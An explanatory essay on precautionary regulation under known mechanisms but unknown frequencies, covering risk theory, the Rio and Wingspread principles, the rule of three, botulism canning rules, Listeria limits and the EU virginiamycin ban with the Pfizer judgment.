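# Precautionary regulation when the mechanism of harm is known but its frequency is not: food, industrial accidents and advanced AI

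## Knowing how a harm happens without knowing how often

Precautionary regulation restricts or controls an activity before anyone has established how much harm it does. Governments use it mostly where the possible harm is serious or hard to undo. Versions of it exist in environmental law, food safety law, and the regulation of chemical plants and nuclear power, and since 2023 AI developers and lawmakers have been writing their own for the most capable AI models. In many of these cases, the people in charge can explain quite well how the harm would happen but cannot say how many times it will happen per year or per million uses.

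For road crashes, both the mechanism and the approximate frequency are known. A driver doing 100 km/h who looks at a phone for two seconds covers about 56 metres without seeing the road, and if traffic has stopped within that distance, the car hits it. Police and hospitals record crashes and injuries, so an insurer can estimate fairly closely how many crashes a million drivers will have next year.

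Engineers can describe in detail how a tank of liquid chlorine could harm the town beside it. A valve fails, the liquid escapes and boils into a gas heavier than air, and the gas drifts along the ground into houses and burns people's lungs. But if the tank has never leaked and few other tanks resemble it closely, there is very little data for estimating how often such leaks happen.

With chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, even the mechanism of harm was unknown at first. For decades chemists regarded them as inert and harmless. Nobody worked out until the 1970s that they could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, so nobody could estimate the frequency of that harm before then.

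A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it ever does, so the chlorine is a hazard even in a tank that doesn't leak. The mechanism is the chain of causes by which a hazard produces harm. For the chlorine, a valve fails, a gas cloud escapes and people breathe it in. Frequency is how often the harm occurs per year, per use or per unit, and severity is how bad it is when it does. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

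The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A hazard that kills one person at a time, 100 times a year, and a hazard that kills 10,000 people once a century both cause 100 deaths a year on average. Ten years of records will show about 1,000 deaths from the first hazard, but there is a roughly 90% chance that they will show none from the second. Rare and severe harms therefore tend to have unknown frequencies even where records are good.

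### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The usual starting point is the distinction that the economist Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. With a risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation (as with dice) or from past statistics (as with house fires). With an uncertainty they do not, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no such group. An insurer can predict the yearly cost of fires across ten thousand houses, but the founder of a new business has no similar group of cases to use. Regulators also use "risk" for harms whose likelihood nobody can measure.

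Knight thought that even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them by almost any common element, so the line between risk and uncertainty is blurrier than his definitions suggest. An engineer who groups all pressurised tanks together, whatever they hold, will get a rough idea of how often the chlorine tank might fail. Knight also argued that a sensible person rarely treats a gamble as a one-off, since there will be other gambles and the results partly even out. He made an exception for decisions that put someone's whole fortune or life at stake.

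Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, extended Knight's two conditions, risk and uncertainty, to four by asking separately how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the likelihoods.

| | People can describe the outcomes | People dispute the outcomes or have not thought of them |
|---|---|---|
| **People know the likelihoods** | Risk: road crashes | Ambiguity: a dam that will certainly flood a valley, where residents disagree about which losses matter |
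| **People do not know the likelihoods** | Uncertainty: the chlorine tank | Ignorance: chlorofluorocarbons before the 1970s |

Unlike the other categories, ambiguity can persist after the event. People may agree on what a dam did and still disagree about whether the lost farms or the lost wildlife were the greater harm. Stirling classed ozone depletion and BSE (mad cow disease) as cases of ignorance because the mechanisms themselves surprised experts.

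Harms with a known mechanism and an unknown frequency belong in the bottom left of the table, under uncertainty, but a harm can change category as people learn more about it. Chlorofluorocarbons left the ignorance category when chemists found the mechanism, and enough years of counting how often a harm occurs can turn an uncertainty into a risk. Stirling also warned that real cases usually mix the four categories. For example, the chlorine tank may fail in a way no engineer has imagined, and the town may not agree on how much danger is acceptable.

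*The Idea of Precaution*, a work on the ethics of regulating new biotechnologies, addresses cases where the damage scenarios are clear but the basis for calculating their probability is weak. French and Italian writers reserve the word "prevention" for harms with a calculable probability and "precaution" for the rest. The work examines the thesis that a duty to take protective measures exists even when all anyone knows about the probability is that it is greater than zero. Almost every possible harm meets that condition, so a further one, such as severity, must largely determine which harms trigger the duty.

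Scholars disagree about whether a regulator in this position should still put a number on the likelihood. Stirling thinks that risk assessment, by definition, does not apply under uncertainty, and he borrows the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti's phrase that probabilities "do not exist" there. The phrase fits his argument awkwardly, because de Finetti denied that probabilities exist in the world at all, for dice as much as for chlorine tanks. He held that a person can attach a degree of belief to any event, so a regulator can always produce a number. Knight also accepted that people facing a single decision express their opinion as odds.

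Stirling has better evidence that numerical risk estimates can be unreliable. *Keep it complex*, his 2010 article in *Nature*, compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny error ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Stirling accepted that risk methods can work for road-safety statistics and familiar diseases, where there are plenty of cases to count.

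### The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is the rule that scientific uncertainty alone does not justify postponing protection against serious harm. It became a legal principle in German environmental policy, as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and then spread through international treaties.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the version of the precautionary principle that the most states have accepted. The states agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" would not excuse them from taking "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". This is the weak form of the principle because it rules out only one reason for waiting. A government can still comply if it holds back because a measure costs too much. Principle 15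 does not specify who must produce the evidence, and in practice this burden of proof tends to stay with whoever wants the restriction.

The strong form of the precautionary principle came from a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation, where 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on a statement. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which had convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Unlike the Rio Declaration, the statement did not require the threatened harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also moved the burden of proof to "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The network explained that those responsible for an activity must vouch that it is harmless and answer for any damage.

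The choice between the Rio and Wingspread wordings matters a great deal for the chlorine tank. Under Rio, a regulator who wants new safeguards must still make a case that the tank threatens serious damage, but doesn't have to wait for certainty. Under Wingspread, the owner must show that the tank is safe. If the evidence is too weak to show either, the side with the burden of proof loses, and the evidence is nearly always too weak when the frequency of harm is unknown.

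Stirling complains that people lump together separate matters under "the burden of proof": how strong the evidence must be, who has to do the persuading and who pays for the research. A law can split them, for example by making a company pay for the tests while leaving the regulator to prove danger. Stirling's list of precautionary measures includes options short of a ban, such as licensing, containment, monitoring, labelling and liability rules.

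The evidence threshold is how much evidence of a danger a regulator needs before it may act. People often confuse it with the action threshold, which is the measured level at which a duty begins. Drink-driving law has both. The evidence threshold is how strong the evidence that alcohol makes drivers crash must be before a legislature restricts them. The action threshold is the limit the law then sets, which in most US states is 0.08% alcohol in the blood. The police do not have to show that a driver at 0.09% was about to crash.

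Lawmakers can set the evidence threshold and the action threshold independently. They can act on slight evidence but set a generous limit, or require strong evidence and then set a strict one. European Union courts developed a legal test for the evidence threshold in a dispute over an antibiotic in animal feed. The action threshold for a chemical plant is usually a quantity in tonnes.

### What a clean record can prove

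The owner of a hazard that has never caused an accident will naturally cite its safety record. How strong this evidence is depends on the length of the record, and statisticians have a simple formula for judging it, called the rule of three.

Suppose that each use of a product has the same chance *p* of causing harm, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* uses in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

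(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one run in twenty would be free of harm. The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero.

After 1,000 clean trials the ceiling is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If people use the product ten million times a year, a rate of 0.3% means 30,000 harms a year. A tester needs about 3 million clean trials to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million. A single accident raises the ceiling to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester then needs about 4.7 million trials in total. For the chlorine tank, where each year of operation counts as one trial, 30 clean years only lower the ceiling to about 10% a year.

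In *Keep it complex*, Stirling repeats the old warning that absence of evidence of harm is not evidence of its absence. More exactly, the strength of the evidence depends on the rate of harm being tested. A thousand trials without harm are excellent evidence against a rate of 1%, which would produce such a result only about once in 23,000 runs, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million, which would produce it 99.9% of the time.

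Using trials to estimate how often a harm occurs requires assumptions that often fail. The trials have to be independent. A thousand tests on valves from one batch of metal are close to one test repeated, and they provide little evidence about the next batch. The trials also have to resemble real use. Braking tests on dry roads cannot set an upper limit on the crash rate on ice, and ordinary operation, however long, does not show what happens when somebody tampers with a valve. Finally, the tester has to notice the harm, which is difficult if it takes years to appear. Most of these failures make the harm look rarer than it is, although trials harsher than real use err on the side of caution by overstating it.

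The formula also poses a problem for the Wingspread position. However large *n* becomes, 3/*n* never reaches zero, so no amount of testing can prove that an activity is harmless. Anyone who puts the burden of proof on the proponent has to say what rate of harm is low enough or accept some other kind of evidence. Nuclear engineers, for example, cannot run a reactor for a million years, so they calculate accident rates from the failure rates of its parts.

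### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who does not know how often a harm occurs may restrict something harmless or permit something harmful. With a fixed body of evidence, lowering the threshold for restriction makes the first mistake more likely and the second less likely, so only better evidence can reduce both.

How low the threshold should go depends on what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the regulator's degree of belief that a product is harmful, *H* the loss from permitting it if it is, and *C* the loss from restricting it if it is not. Restriction is the better bet when *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*, which works out as

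*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the two losses are equal, the regulator should restrict the product once it thinks harm is more likely than not. If permitting a harmful product would be 99 times worse than restricting a harmless one, a 1% chance of harm is enough. This is a fair reason for the Rio Declaration's focus on serious or irreversible damage. The regulator must still judge *q*, and people may disagree about *H* and *C*. But in the second case, the regulator can ask whether *q* could plausibly be above 1%, which is easier than finding its exact value.

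Wrongly restricting a harmless product is also harder to detect than wrongly allowing a harmful one. Someone may eventually count a harmful product's victims, but a restriction stops the use that would have shown a product to be harmless. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* says that precautionary measures are supposed to be provisional, but regulators do not commonly review them, and a ban tends to harden the public's belief that the technology is intolerably dangerous. The OECD worries that overly rigid precaution will block technologies that would reduce carbon emissions, and argues that doing nothing about climate change is often not the cautious choice.

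Stirling, who defends the precautionary principle, agrees with its critics that regulators should apply it to every option, including business as usual. The Wingspread participants also wanted all the alternatives examined. If the chlorine in the tank disinfects the town's drinking water, closing the tank can also cause harm by a known mechanism, and doctors have been counting deaths from dirty water for well over a century.

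## Botulism and Listeria: limits on bacteria in food

*Clostridium botulinum* is a soil bacterium that survives heat and drought as a spore, a dormant cell with a tough coat. Most people can swallow the spores without harm, but infants and some people with weakened immune systems cannot. People usually get botulism by eating food in which spores have germinated and the resulting bacteria have multiplied and released a nerve toxin. Germination requires moisture, low acidity and almost no oxygen, and a sealed can of vegetables at room temperature provides all three. Boiling the can kills growing bacteria but leaves many spores alive. The toxin paralyses muscles, including those used for breathing, and 5 to 10% of victims still die.

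Nobody knows how many cans contain spores before cooking, or how many would make someone ill. In *Food Safety Objective Approach for Controlling Clostridium botulinum Growth and Toxin Production*, Anderson, Larkin and colleagues (2011) found too few data to estimate the number of illnesses per million cans sold, because they knew of no case of botulism from a properly processed can.

Canners do not need to know how many cans contain botulism spores, because they cook every can as if it held more spores than any real can does. That cooking time is long enough whether one can in ten contains spores or one in ten thousand.

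### The 12-D rule

Heat kills a roughly constant fraction of spores in each unit of time. The D-value is the time needed to kill 90% of them at a given temperature. If a can starts with *N*₀ spores, the number left after *t* minutes is

*N* = *N*₀ × 10^(−*t*/*D*)

Canners commonly use a D-value, the time needed to kill 90% of the spores, of 0.21 minutes for *C. botulinum* at 121.1°C (250°F). After 0.21 minutes 10% of the spores survive, and after 0.42 minutes 1% do. Twelve such reductions take 12 × 0.21 = 2.52 minutes and leave one spore in a trillion (10^12). *Sterilizing Symbols (D, Z, F)* (1972), a US Food and Drug Administration note for inspectors, gives the example of a can that starts with 10,000 spores. After the full cook, in theory one living spore remains per hundred million such cans.

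Some laboratories have measured D-values as high as 0.25 minutes, so canners often round the cook up to three minutes. The can stays in the pressure cooker longer than that, because the three minutes only start to count as the centre of the food gets hot. Every 10°C drop in cooking temperature makes the required time about ten times longer, so the 2.5-minute cook becomes 25 minutes at 111.1°C.

The number twelve goes back to an experiment that Esty and Meyer published in 1922. Canners had started paying for botulism research after poisoned olives killed several people in 1919 and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, frightened the public away from canned food. According to Tucker's *100 years of thermal processing research* (2023), Esty and Meyer collected 109 strains from soil, vegetables and outbreaks, concentrated the spores, sealed them in small glass tubes and heated the tubes in an oil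 bath. The toughest samples took 4 minutes at 120°C to kill, equivalent to about 2.8 minutes at 121.1°C.

Those samples contained about 60 billion spores. Nearly eleven tenfold reductions would leave a single spore, and twelve would leave an average of 0.06, so usually none. Later researchers therefore expressed the 1922 result as twelve D-values. The number twelve reflects how many spores two scientists could fit in a tube, not an estimate of how many spores are in food or a decision about how many deaths the public would accept.

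Tucker calculated that a millilitre packed solid with spores would hold about 2.9 trillion of them, and that twelve tenfold reductions would leave about three alive. Real food contains far fewer spores. He cites circumstantial evidence that the older method of boiling cans for about three hours, common until 1930, controlled the spores found naturally in food. That treatment equalled roughly one minute at 121.1°C, or about five reductions. If this evidence is right, the other seven are a safety margin. Anderson and colleagues point out that this margin helps when a can heats more slowly than expected or a worker makes a small mistake.

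Nobody could confirm a survival rate of one in 10^12 by counting, because by the rule of three a canner would need about 3 × 10^12 trials with no survivors. The food engineer Micha Peleg has also questioned the assumption that spores die at a constant rate. If a few spores die much more slowly than the rest, more will survive than the formula predicts. This is a reasonable worry about the last few tenfold reductions in general, but Esty and Meyer killed every one of 60 billion spores of their most resistant strains, so for those strains almost eleven of the twelve reductions have been observed.

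For the foods it regulates, the FDA requires "commercial sterility", not the twelve reductions. Commercial sterility means that heating leaves nothing able to grow in the can under normal storage and no living microbe that matters for public health. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees canned meat, once proposed a legal 12-log standard, as its *Elimination of Trichinae Control Regulations* recounts.

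### Bon Vivant and the US canning rules

In the summer of 1971 a couple in Westchester County, New York, opened a can of vichyssoise made by the Bon Vivant soup company. Heating food to 80°C for ten minutes destroys botulinum toxin, but people eat vichyssoise cold. The husband died and the wife was left paralysed. According to Executive Platforms' *Vichyssoise*, the FDA recalled the 6,444 cans of that batch and found the toxin in five of the first 324 it opened.

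Bon Vivant had begun recalling the batch before the FDA contacted it, but the agency made it recall everything it had canned. The 108-year-old company filed for bankruptcy on 27 July, according to Produce Blue Book. The FDA seized more than 2 million cans. Two years later, Time reported that the government wanted to destroy them all because there was no way to test every can.

Testing a can means opening it, after which it can't be sold. Sampling works when contamination is as common as it was in the vichyssoise batch, where about 1.5% of the opened cans contained toxin. But if only one can in 10,000 were toxic, a tester who opened 324 cans would have about a 97% chance of finding no toxin. The FDA could not tell from samples which of Bon Vivant's other soups were safe, and without reliable records of how long and how hot each batch had cooked, it had little other evidence.

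The federal rules that followed deal with the cooking process. Food Engineering's *The evolution of food safety management systems* dates them to 1971. The present text, FDA's *Thermally Processed Low-Acid Foods Packaged in Hermetically Sealed Containers* (21 CFR Part 113), dates from March 1979. The rules apply to canned foods with a pH above 4.6 and a water activity above 0.85. (Water activity measures how much of the water in a food is available to microbes, on a scale where pure water is 1.) These two numbers are the action threshold, so a canner whose product is above both has to comply even if no one has ever found a spore in it.

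A new canner must register the plant with the FDA within ten days of starting production. It must also file a "scheduled process" for each product, giving the times, temperatures and other conditions of cooking. The company must file before it packs any new product, and inspectors write up companies that fail to do so (FDA 2014). The company must post the process near the equipment or give it to the operator, record what happened to each batch, and document any departure from the schedule. It must also stamp a code on every can. FDA inspectors periodically review the records and check whether the scheduled process is adequate. In an emergency, the codes and records let the agency recall only the affected batches, which it could not safely do with Bon Vivant.

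The burden of proof is therefore on the canner, but it is manageable. The canner must show that each batch was cooked at a temperature and for a time known to kill the spores, not that no can will ever poison anyone. It can do this with a thermometer and a clock.

Canned beef stew caused an outbreak in 1974, after the rules took effect. The next US outbreak that investigators traced to a fault in commercial canning was in July 2007, from hot dog chili sauce. The Institute of Food Technologists' *Keeping Botulism Out of Canned Foods* gives the FDA most of the credit for the long gap. The rules probably helped, but most American botulism came from home canning, and outbreaks from commercial cans were already rare before 1971, so the fall from a few to almost none is hard to attribute to one cause.

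The old standard also has a cost. Food Safety Magazine warns that rules built on 90-year-old data may be slowing new ways of preserving food. A company that sterilises with high pressure cannot easily show that its method equals three minutes at 121.1°C, and the microbe hardest to kill with pressure or chemicals may not be *C. botulinum* at all. Anderson and colleagues would rather set a limit on what is in the food when someone eats it, and let producers choose how to meet it:

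*H*₀ − Σ*R* + Σ*I* ≤ *FSO*

*H*₀ is the starting level of the bacterium, Σ*R* the total reduction, Σ*I* the total later increase, and *FSO* (food safety objective) the highest level allowed when the food is eaten. All are measured in powers of ten. In a properly cooked can, Σ*R* is at least 12 and Σ*I* is zero. For foods that people eat cold from the refrigerator, Σ*R* may be zero, and the producer has to limit Σ*I*.

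### Listeria: one mechanism, two limits

*Listeria monocytogenes* is common in soil, in food and on the floors and drains of food factories. Unlike most bacteria that cause food poisoning, it can grow in a refrigerator. It is therefore mainly a problem in ready-to-eat foods, such as soft cheese, smoked fish and sliced meat, which are kept cold for days or weeks and eaten without further cooking. In vulnerable people, the bacteria can pass through the gut wall and reach the blood, the brain or, during pregnancy, the womb. This illness, called invasive listeriosis, kills 20 to 30% of those who get it.

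Regulators in the United States and the European Union agree on all this but have set different limits. Under the American "zero tolerance" policy, as it stood in 2004, a ready-to-eat food failed if a laboratory detected any *Listeria* in a 25-gram sample. This is equivalent to 0.04 colony-forming units (CFU) per gram. A CFU is a living cell, or clump of cells, that grows into a visible colony on a laboratory plate. The EU permits up to 100 CFU per gram in many ready-to-eat foods, 2,500 times as much, but allows no detectable *Listeria* in foods for infants or special medical purposes.

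In 2004 two United Nations agencies published FAO/WHO's *Risk assessment of Listeria monocytogenes in ready-to-eat foods*, which compared the limits. The assessors needed to know how likely a person is to fall ill after eating a given number of cells. Nobody can ethically feed *Listeria* to volunteers, and mice are far more susceptible than people, so they used a simple equation and worked backwards from national illness statistics:

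*P* = 1 − e^(−*rN*)

*P* is the probability of invasive listeriosis, *N* the number of cells eaten and *r* the probability that any one cell causes the illness. The assessors took US estimates of how much *Listeria* people eat and how many fall ill each year, and solved for *r*. Their most cautious value of *r* for vulnerable people was 5.85 × 10^−12. A 31.6-gram serving at the EU limit contains 3,160 cells, which makes *P* about 1 in 54 million.

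Under this equation, any dose carries some risk. At ordinary doses *P* is approximately *r* × *N*, so ten times as many cells means ten times the risk. One serving at 10 million CFU per gram is therefore as dangerous as 10,000 servings at 1,000 CFU per gram.

The assessors then applied the equation to the 64 billion servings of ready-to-eat food that Americans ate each year. If every serving met the American limit, they predicted 0.5 cases of listeriosis a year. If every serving met a limit of 100 CFU per gram, they predicted 5.7. They took 2,130 cases as the actual baseline. Even if all 64 billion servings had exactly 100 CFU per gram, a level far above that of the real food supply, they predicted only 1,185 cases.

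So nearly all the illness must come from food that breaks both limits by a wide margin. About one serving in 7,500 contained more than a million CFU per gram, and on the assessors' figures these servings account for roughly three quarters of all cases. They also worked out how the number of cases would change with the share of servings this badly contaminated:

| Servings at 1,000,000 CFU per gram | Cases a year with a limit of 0.04 | Cases a year with a limit of 100 |
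|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.0001% | 12.3 | 17.4 |
| 0.001% | 119 | 124 |
| 0.018% | 2,133 | 2,133 |

In the bottom row, which is close to the real number of cases, the choice of limit makes no visible difference.

The value of *r* is uncertain because it depends heavily on a guess about the most contaminated serving anyone eats. When the assessors checked their estimates against two real outbreaks, one matched well and the other was off by a factor of about 1,000. The second outbreak, from butter, struck transplant patients in a Finnish hospital, who may have been unusually vulnerable or exposed to an unusually dangerous strain. An error in *r* would not change the finding that heavily contaminated servings cause most of the illness, because *r* multiplies the risk of every serving equally. That finding rests on risk rising in proportion to dose and on the estimates of how contaminated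 food is, and both would have to be badly wrong to overturn it.

Servings get so contaminated largely because the bacteria grow in the food. Milk and ice cream start out with similar levels of contamination, but the assessors estimated that milk causes about 350 times as many cases per serving, because *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator but not in a freezer. One cell in 25 grams needs only about eleven doublings to reach 100 CFU per gram.

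### Does zero tolerance discourage testing?

Critics of zero tolerance argue that it discourages companies from testing. A company that finds a single cell in its products cannot legally sell the batch and may have to recall it, but it can keep selling if it doesn't test. A limit of 100 CFU per gram would let companies look for *Listeria* in their factories and clean up small amounts before they grew.

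FAO/WHO considered a hypothetical country that raised its limit from 0.04 to 100 CFU per gram. If companies responded by testing so much more that the share of badly contaminated servings fell from 0.018% to 0.001%, predicted cases would fall from 2,133 to 124. FAO/WHO concluded that how well producers comply with a limit may matter more than what the limit is.

The weakness in this argument is its assumption that companies would test more under a looser limit. The assessment contains no evidence that they would, and it warns that loosening the limit would increase illness if companies carried on as before. The American data also don't suggest that zero tolerance was failing badly. Reported listeriosis in the United States fell from 0.5 to 0.3 cases per 100,000 people between 1996 and 2001, with the strict limit in place. In the EU, which has a looser limit, cases rose by 15.9% between 2021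 and 2022. Neither trend proves much, since diagnosis, diet and the age of the population also affect the count.

Regulators can also address the incentive directly by requiring companies to test. EU law already requires them to sample processing areas and equipment for *Listeria* where necessary, according to the Food Safety Authority of Ireland's guide *What is Listeria monocytogenes*. Finding the bacteria in a drain can alert a company to a problem before any food fails a test.

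### What an EU producer must show

For foods in which *Listeria* can grow, a producer may use the EU's 100 CFU limit only after satisfying the national authority that the count will stay at or below 100 until the end of the product's shelf life. Producers usually show this with shelf-life studies, for example by adding *Listeria* to the food, storing it as a shop and a customer would, and counting the cells. A producer who cannot show this must meet the stricter standard of no detectable *Listeria* in 25 grams.

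Until recently the stricter standard applied only before the food left the producer's control, and nothing replaced it during transport or in shops, where bacteria could keep growing. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024), the stricter standard has applied since 1 July 2026 for as long as the food is on the market. The Commission cited the rise in cases and an unusually high number of deaths in 2022. It used its ordinary powers over food hygiene, not the separate precautionary article in EU food law. Food Safety News' *EU Commission adopts extended Listeria in RTE food rules* (2024) reported that Belgium voted against the change and Finland abstained.

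Suppose an inspector finds 10 CFU of Listeria per gram in each of two soft cheeses from a shop. One maker has shelf-life data that the authority accepts, so its cheese passes, while the other has none, so its cheese fails. An industry expert quoted in Food Manufacture's *Misinformation circulates around new EU Listeria rules* (2026) said that the only change was to "the penalty of not having satisfactory data".

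It is reasonable to treat the two cheeses differently because the inspector cannot know how many cells there will be in a fortnight, and only the first maker has shown that the number will stay low. Product tests are a poor substitute for this evidence. The regulation calls for five samples from a batch, and if 1% of the packs are contaminated, all five will test negative about 95% of the time.

The Commission's reasons for choosing 100 are less convincing. The regulation states that it is "scientifically recognised" that, for consumers other than infants and people with weakened immunity, only food above 100 CFU per gram is potentially harmful. The FAO/WHO equation has no such cut-off, and people with weakened immunity buy the same cheese as other consumers. In French data cited in the assessment, transplant patients had about 2,600 times the risk of a healthy person under 65. The limit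 is better understood as a level that producers can achieve and at which the risk is very small for most people.

### Hazard analysis and "reasonably foreseeable" hazards

Food companies also have to handle hazards for which no one has set a numerical limit, and they usually do this through hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A company lists what could go wrong at each step of production, identifies the steps where control is essential, and sets a measurable limit for each. It then monitors those steps, plans what to do when one misses its limit, checks that the system works and keeps records. In a cannery, the main control point is the cooking step, which has limits on time and temperature. A plant that makes cold-smoked salmon has no step that reliably kills *Listeria*, so it must rely on salt, cold, clean equipment and a short shelf life.

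According to Anderson and colleagues, the principle behind HACCP is that controls should be stricter the more likely and severe the illness is. This requires a judgment about likelihood, but a company can make a rough one from experience and published science, without a measured frequency.

In the US, the FDA's rules for implementing the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 require food companies to evaluate every "known or reasonably foreseeable hazard". This includes any hazard that is known to be, or has the potential to be, associated with the food or the factory. The company then assesses how severe the harm would be and how probable it is without preventive measures. If someone who understands safe food production would control the hazard, the company must control it too.

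The first step requires very little evidence. A cheese factory that has never found *Listeria* must still consider it, because the bacterium is known to get into cheese factories. The second step is to assess the probability of harm without controls, so a company cannot rely on a clean record that its existing controls produced. The Department of Agriculture's older HACCP rules for meat use the narrower phrase "reasonably likely to occur", which covers hazards that have occurred before or have a reasonable possibility of occurring. Canners who follow Part 113 don't have to repeat these two steps for the microbes it already covers.

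Whether a hazard is foreseeable depends on what experts know at the time. Researchers did not recognise food as the main source of listeriosis until several large outbreaks in the 1980s, so a cheese maker who did a careful hazard analysis in 1975 would probably have left out *Listeria*.

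## Virginiamycin: an antibiotic banned in Europe and kept in use in the United States

Virginiamycin is an antibiotic that farmers have mixed into animal feed for decades. In very small doses it makes chickens, pigs and calves gain weight faster on less food. Doctors treat some dangerous infections with closely related drugs, though they do not prescribe virginiamycin itself. In 1998 the European Union had to decide whether feeding virginiamycin to animals might make those drugs ineffective, although nobody had shown that this had ever happened.

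### How animal feed could defeat a medicine

*Enterococcus faecium* lives in the guts of animals and people, usually without harming them. When a chicken eats virginiamycin, the drug suppresses the susceptible bacteria in its gut, leaving more room for resistant ones. After slaughter, some of the resistant bacteria end up on the meat, and people who undercook the chicken or handle it carelessly swallow them. The bacteria may then settle in the person's gut or pass their resistance genes to the *E. faecium* already living there.

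A healthy person would not notice carrying resistant *E. faecium*, but the bacterium can infect the blood of hospital patients with weak immune systems. The standard treatment, vancomycin, was failing increasingly often. Claycamp and Hooberman (2004), in *Risk Assessment of Streptogramin Resistance in Enterococcus faecium*, a draft for the FDA, reported that vancomycin resistance in US hospital-acquired enterococcal infections had risen from under 1% in 1989 to about 25% in intensive care units. Doctors' last resort was Synercid, which the FDA approved in September 1999. Synercid is a mixture of two streptogramins, the same family of antibiotics as virginiamycin. Bacteria that resist one streptogramin often resist the others, so a patient whose bacteria had acquired resistance from a chicken might have no effective drug left.

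Researchers had good evidence for the early steps. In 1998 and 1999, they found streptogramin-resistant *E. faecium* on 237 of 407 supermarket chickens from four US states. They found it in only 3 of 334 human stool samples, which suggests that the later steps are much rarer. But hospitals were not yet using Synercid, so the resistant bacteria had no advantage in people's guts. Once patients started taking the drug, it would kill susceptible bacteria and let a few resistant cells multiply. Nobody knew how often that would happen, or how many of the resistant cells would have come from farms.

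### Denmark's ban and the EU's advisers

On 15 January 1998 Denmark told the European Commission that it would ban virginiamycin in feed from the next day. It relied on a report by its state veterinary laboratory, which had found the same resistance gene, *satA*, in bacteria from farm animals and in bacteria that had infected hospital patients in France. The laboratory conceded no serious risk to Danes existed at the time, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins. But it argued that doctors might need these drugs later, and that by then virginiamycin in feed might have made bacteria resistant to them.

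Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, replied that scientific knowledge about the transfer of resistance to people was inadequate or non-existent. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition (SCAN) for an opinion, which was delivered on 10 July 1998 and largely favoured Pfizer. The committee saw no new evidence that resistance passed from animal bacteria to those in the human gut, and no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It noted that French doctors had gone on using pristinamycin, another streptogramin, with no sign that farm use of virginiamycin had made it less effective.

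SCAN shared the general concern about a pool of resistance genes in farm animals, but thought nobody could make a full risk assessment without "quantitative evidence" of how much resistance passed from livestock. It was confident that no harm would appear while scientists gathered that evidence, and probably not for some years afterwards. Monitoring would detect any significant rise in resistance in the meantime.

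A week later Denmark produced a new experiment in which *satA* had moved between two nearly identical strains of *E. faecium* inside the guts of rats. This showed that the gene can move between bacteria in a living gut, but not that it moves from chicken bacteria to human ones, or how often. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), an article on the court cases that followed, overstates the result by calling it new evidence of transfer from animals to people. SCAN commented only that the study added no new information.

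The EU's member governments, meeting as the Council, banned virginiamycin anyway. Their Regulation 2821/98 of 17 December 1998 also removed the antibiotics bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate from the list of permitted feed additives. Countries that had not already banned these antibiotics had until 30 June 1999 to stop using them. The Council described the ban as an interim measure, and the regulation required the Commission to re-examine it by the end of 2000, based on new research and monitoring.

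### The Pfizer judgment

Pfizer sued to overturn the ban and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime. The court's president refused the suspension in June 1999. According to a press release from the Court of Justice, he reasoned that nobody could rule out a rise in resistance in human medicine, and that the consequences would be very serious if it happened.

The Court of First Instance gave its full ruling three years later in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), known in English as the *Pfizer* judgment. It upheld the ban and set out the evidence threshold EU authorities must meet to invoke the precautionary principle.

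The judges first held that an authority can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious it would be, and before anyone has come to harm. Pfizer had complained that the Council never proved that virginiamycin endangered people, and the judges answered that the Council did not need to prove this.

The judges then ruled that an authority may not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The available science must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if it cannot prove it. Both sides agreed that nobody could ever prove that antibiotics in feed carried no risk, so if authorities could demand zero risk, they could ban any additive they liked.

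The Court of First Instance distinguished a hazard from a risk to explain what evidence the Council needed, which was more than conjecture but less than proof. SCAN had in effect confirmed that virginiamycin was a hazard, but the Council needed evidence of a risk, meaning some probability of harm. The judges did not require a figure for that probability, and nobody had one.

The authority must also first get a scientific assessment from experts who are excellent, independent and transparent. The assessment should be as thorough as circumstances allow, but when there is too little time or data for a full one, the authority may still act on the best evidence available. The judges held that SCAN's one-line dismissal of the rat study did not count as a scientific opinion because it gave no reasons, and that the Council could do without a proper opinion only in exceptional circumstances. They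 found such circumstances here because the earlier SCAN opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments gave the Council enough information to judge the study for itself.

An authority may reject its advisers' conclusions, but it must explain why, and its reasons must meet at least the same scientific standard as the advice. The Council could rely on parts of SCAN's analysis to reject its conclusion. For example, SCAN had suggested other explanations for finding *satA* in both animals and patients, but had not ruled out transfer.

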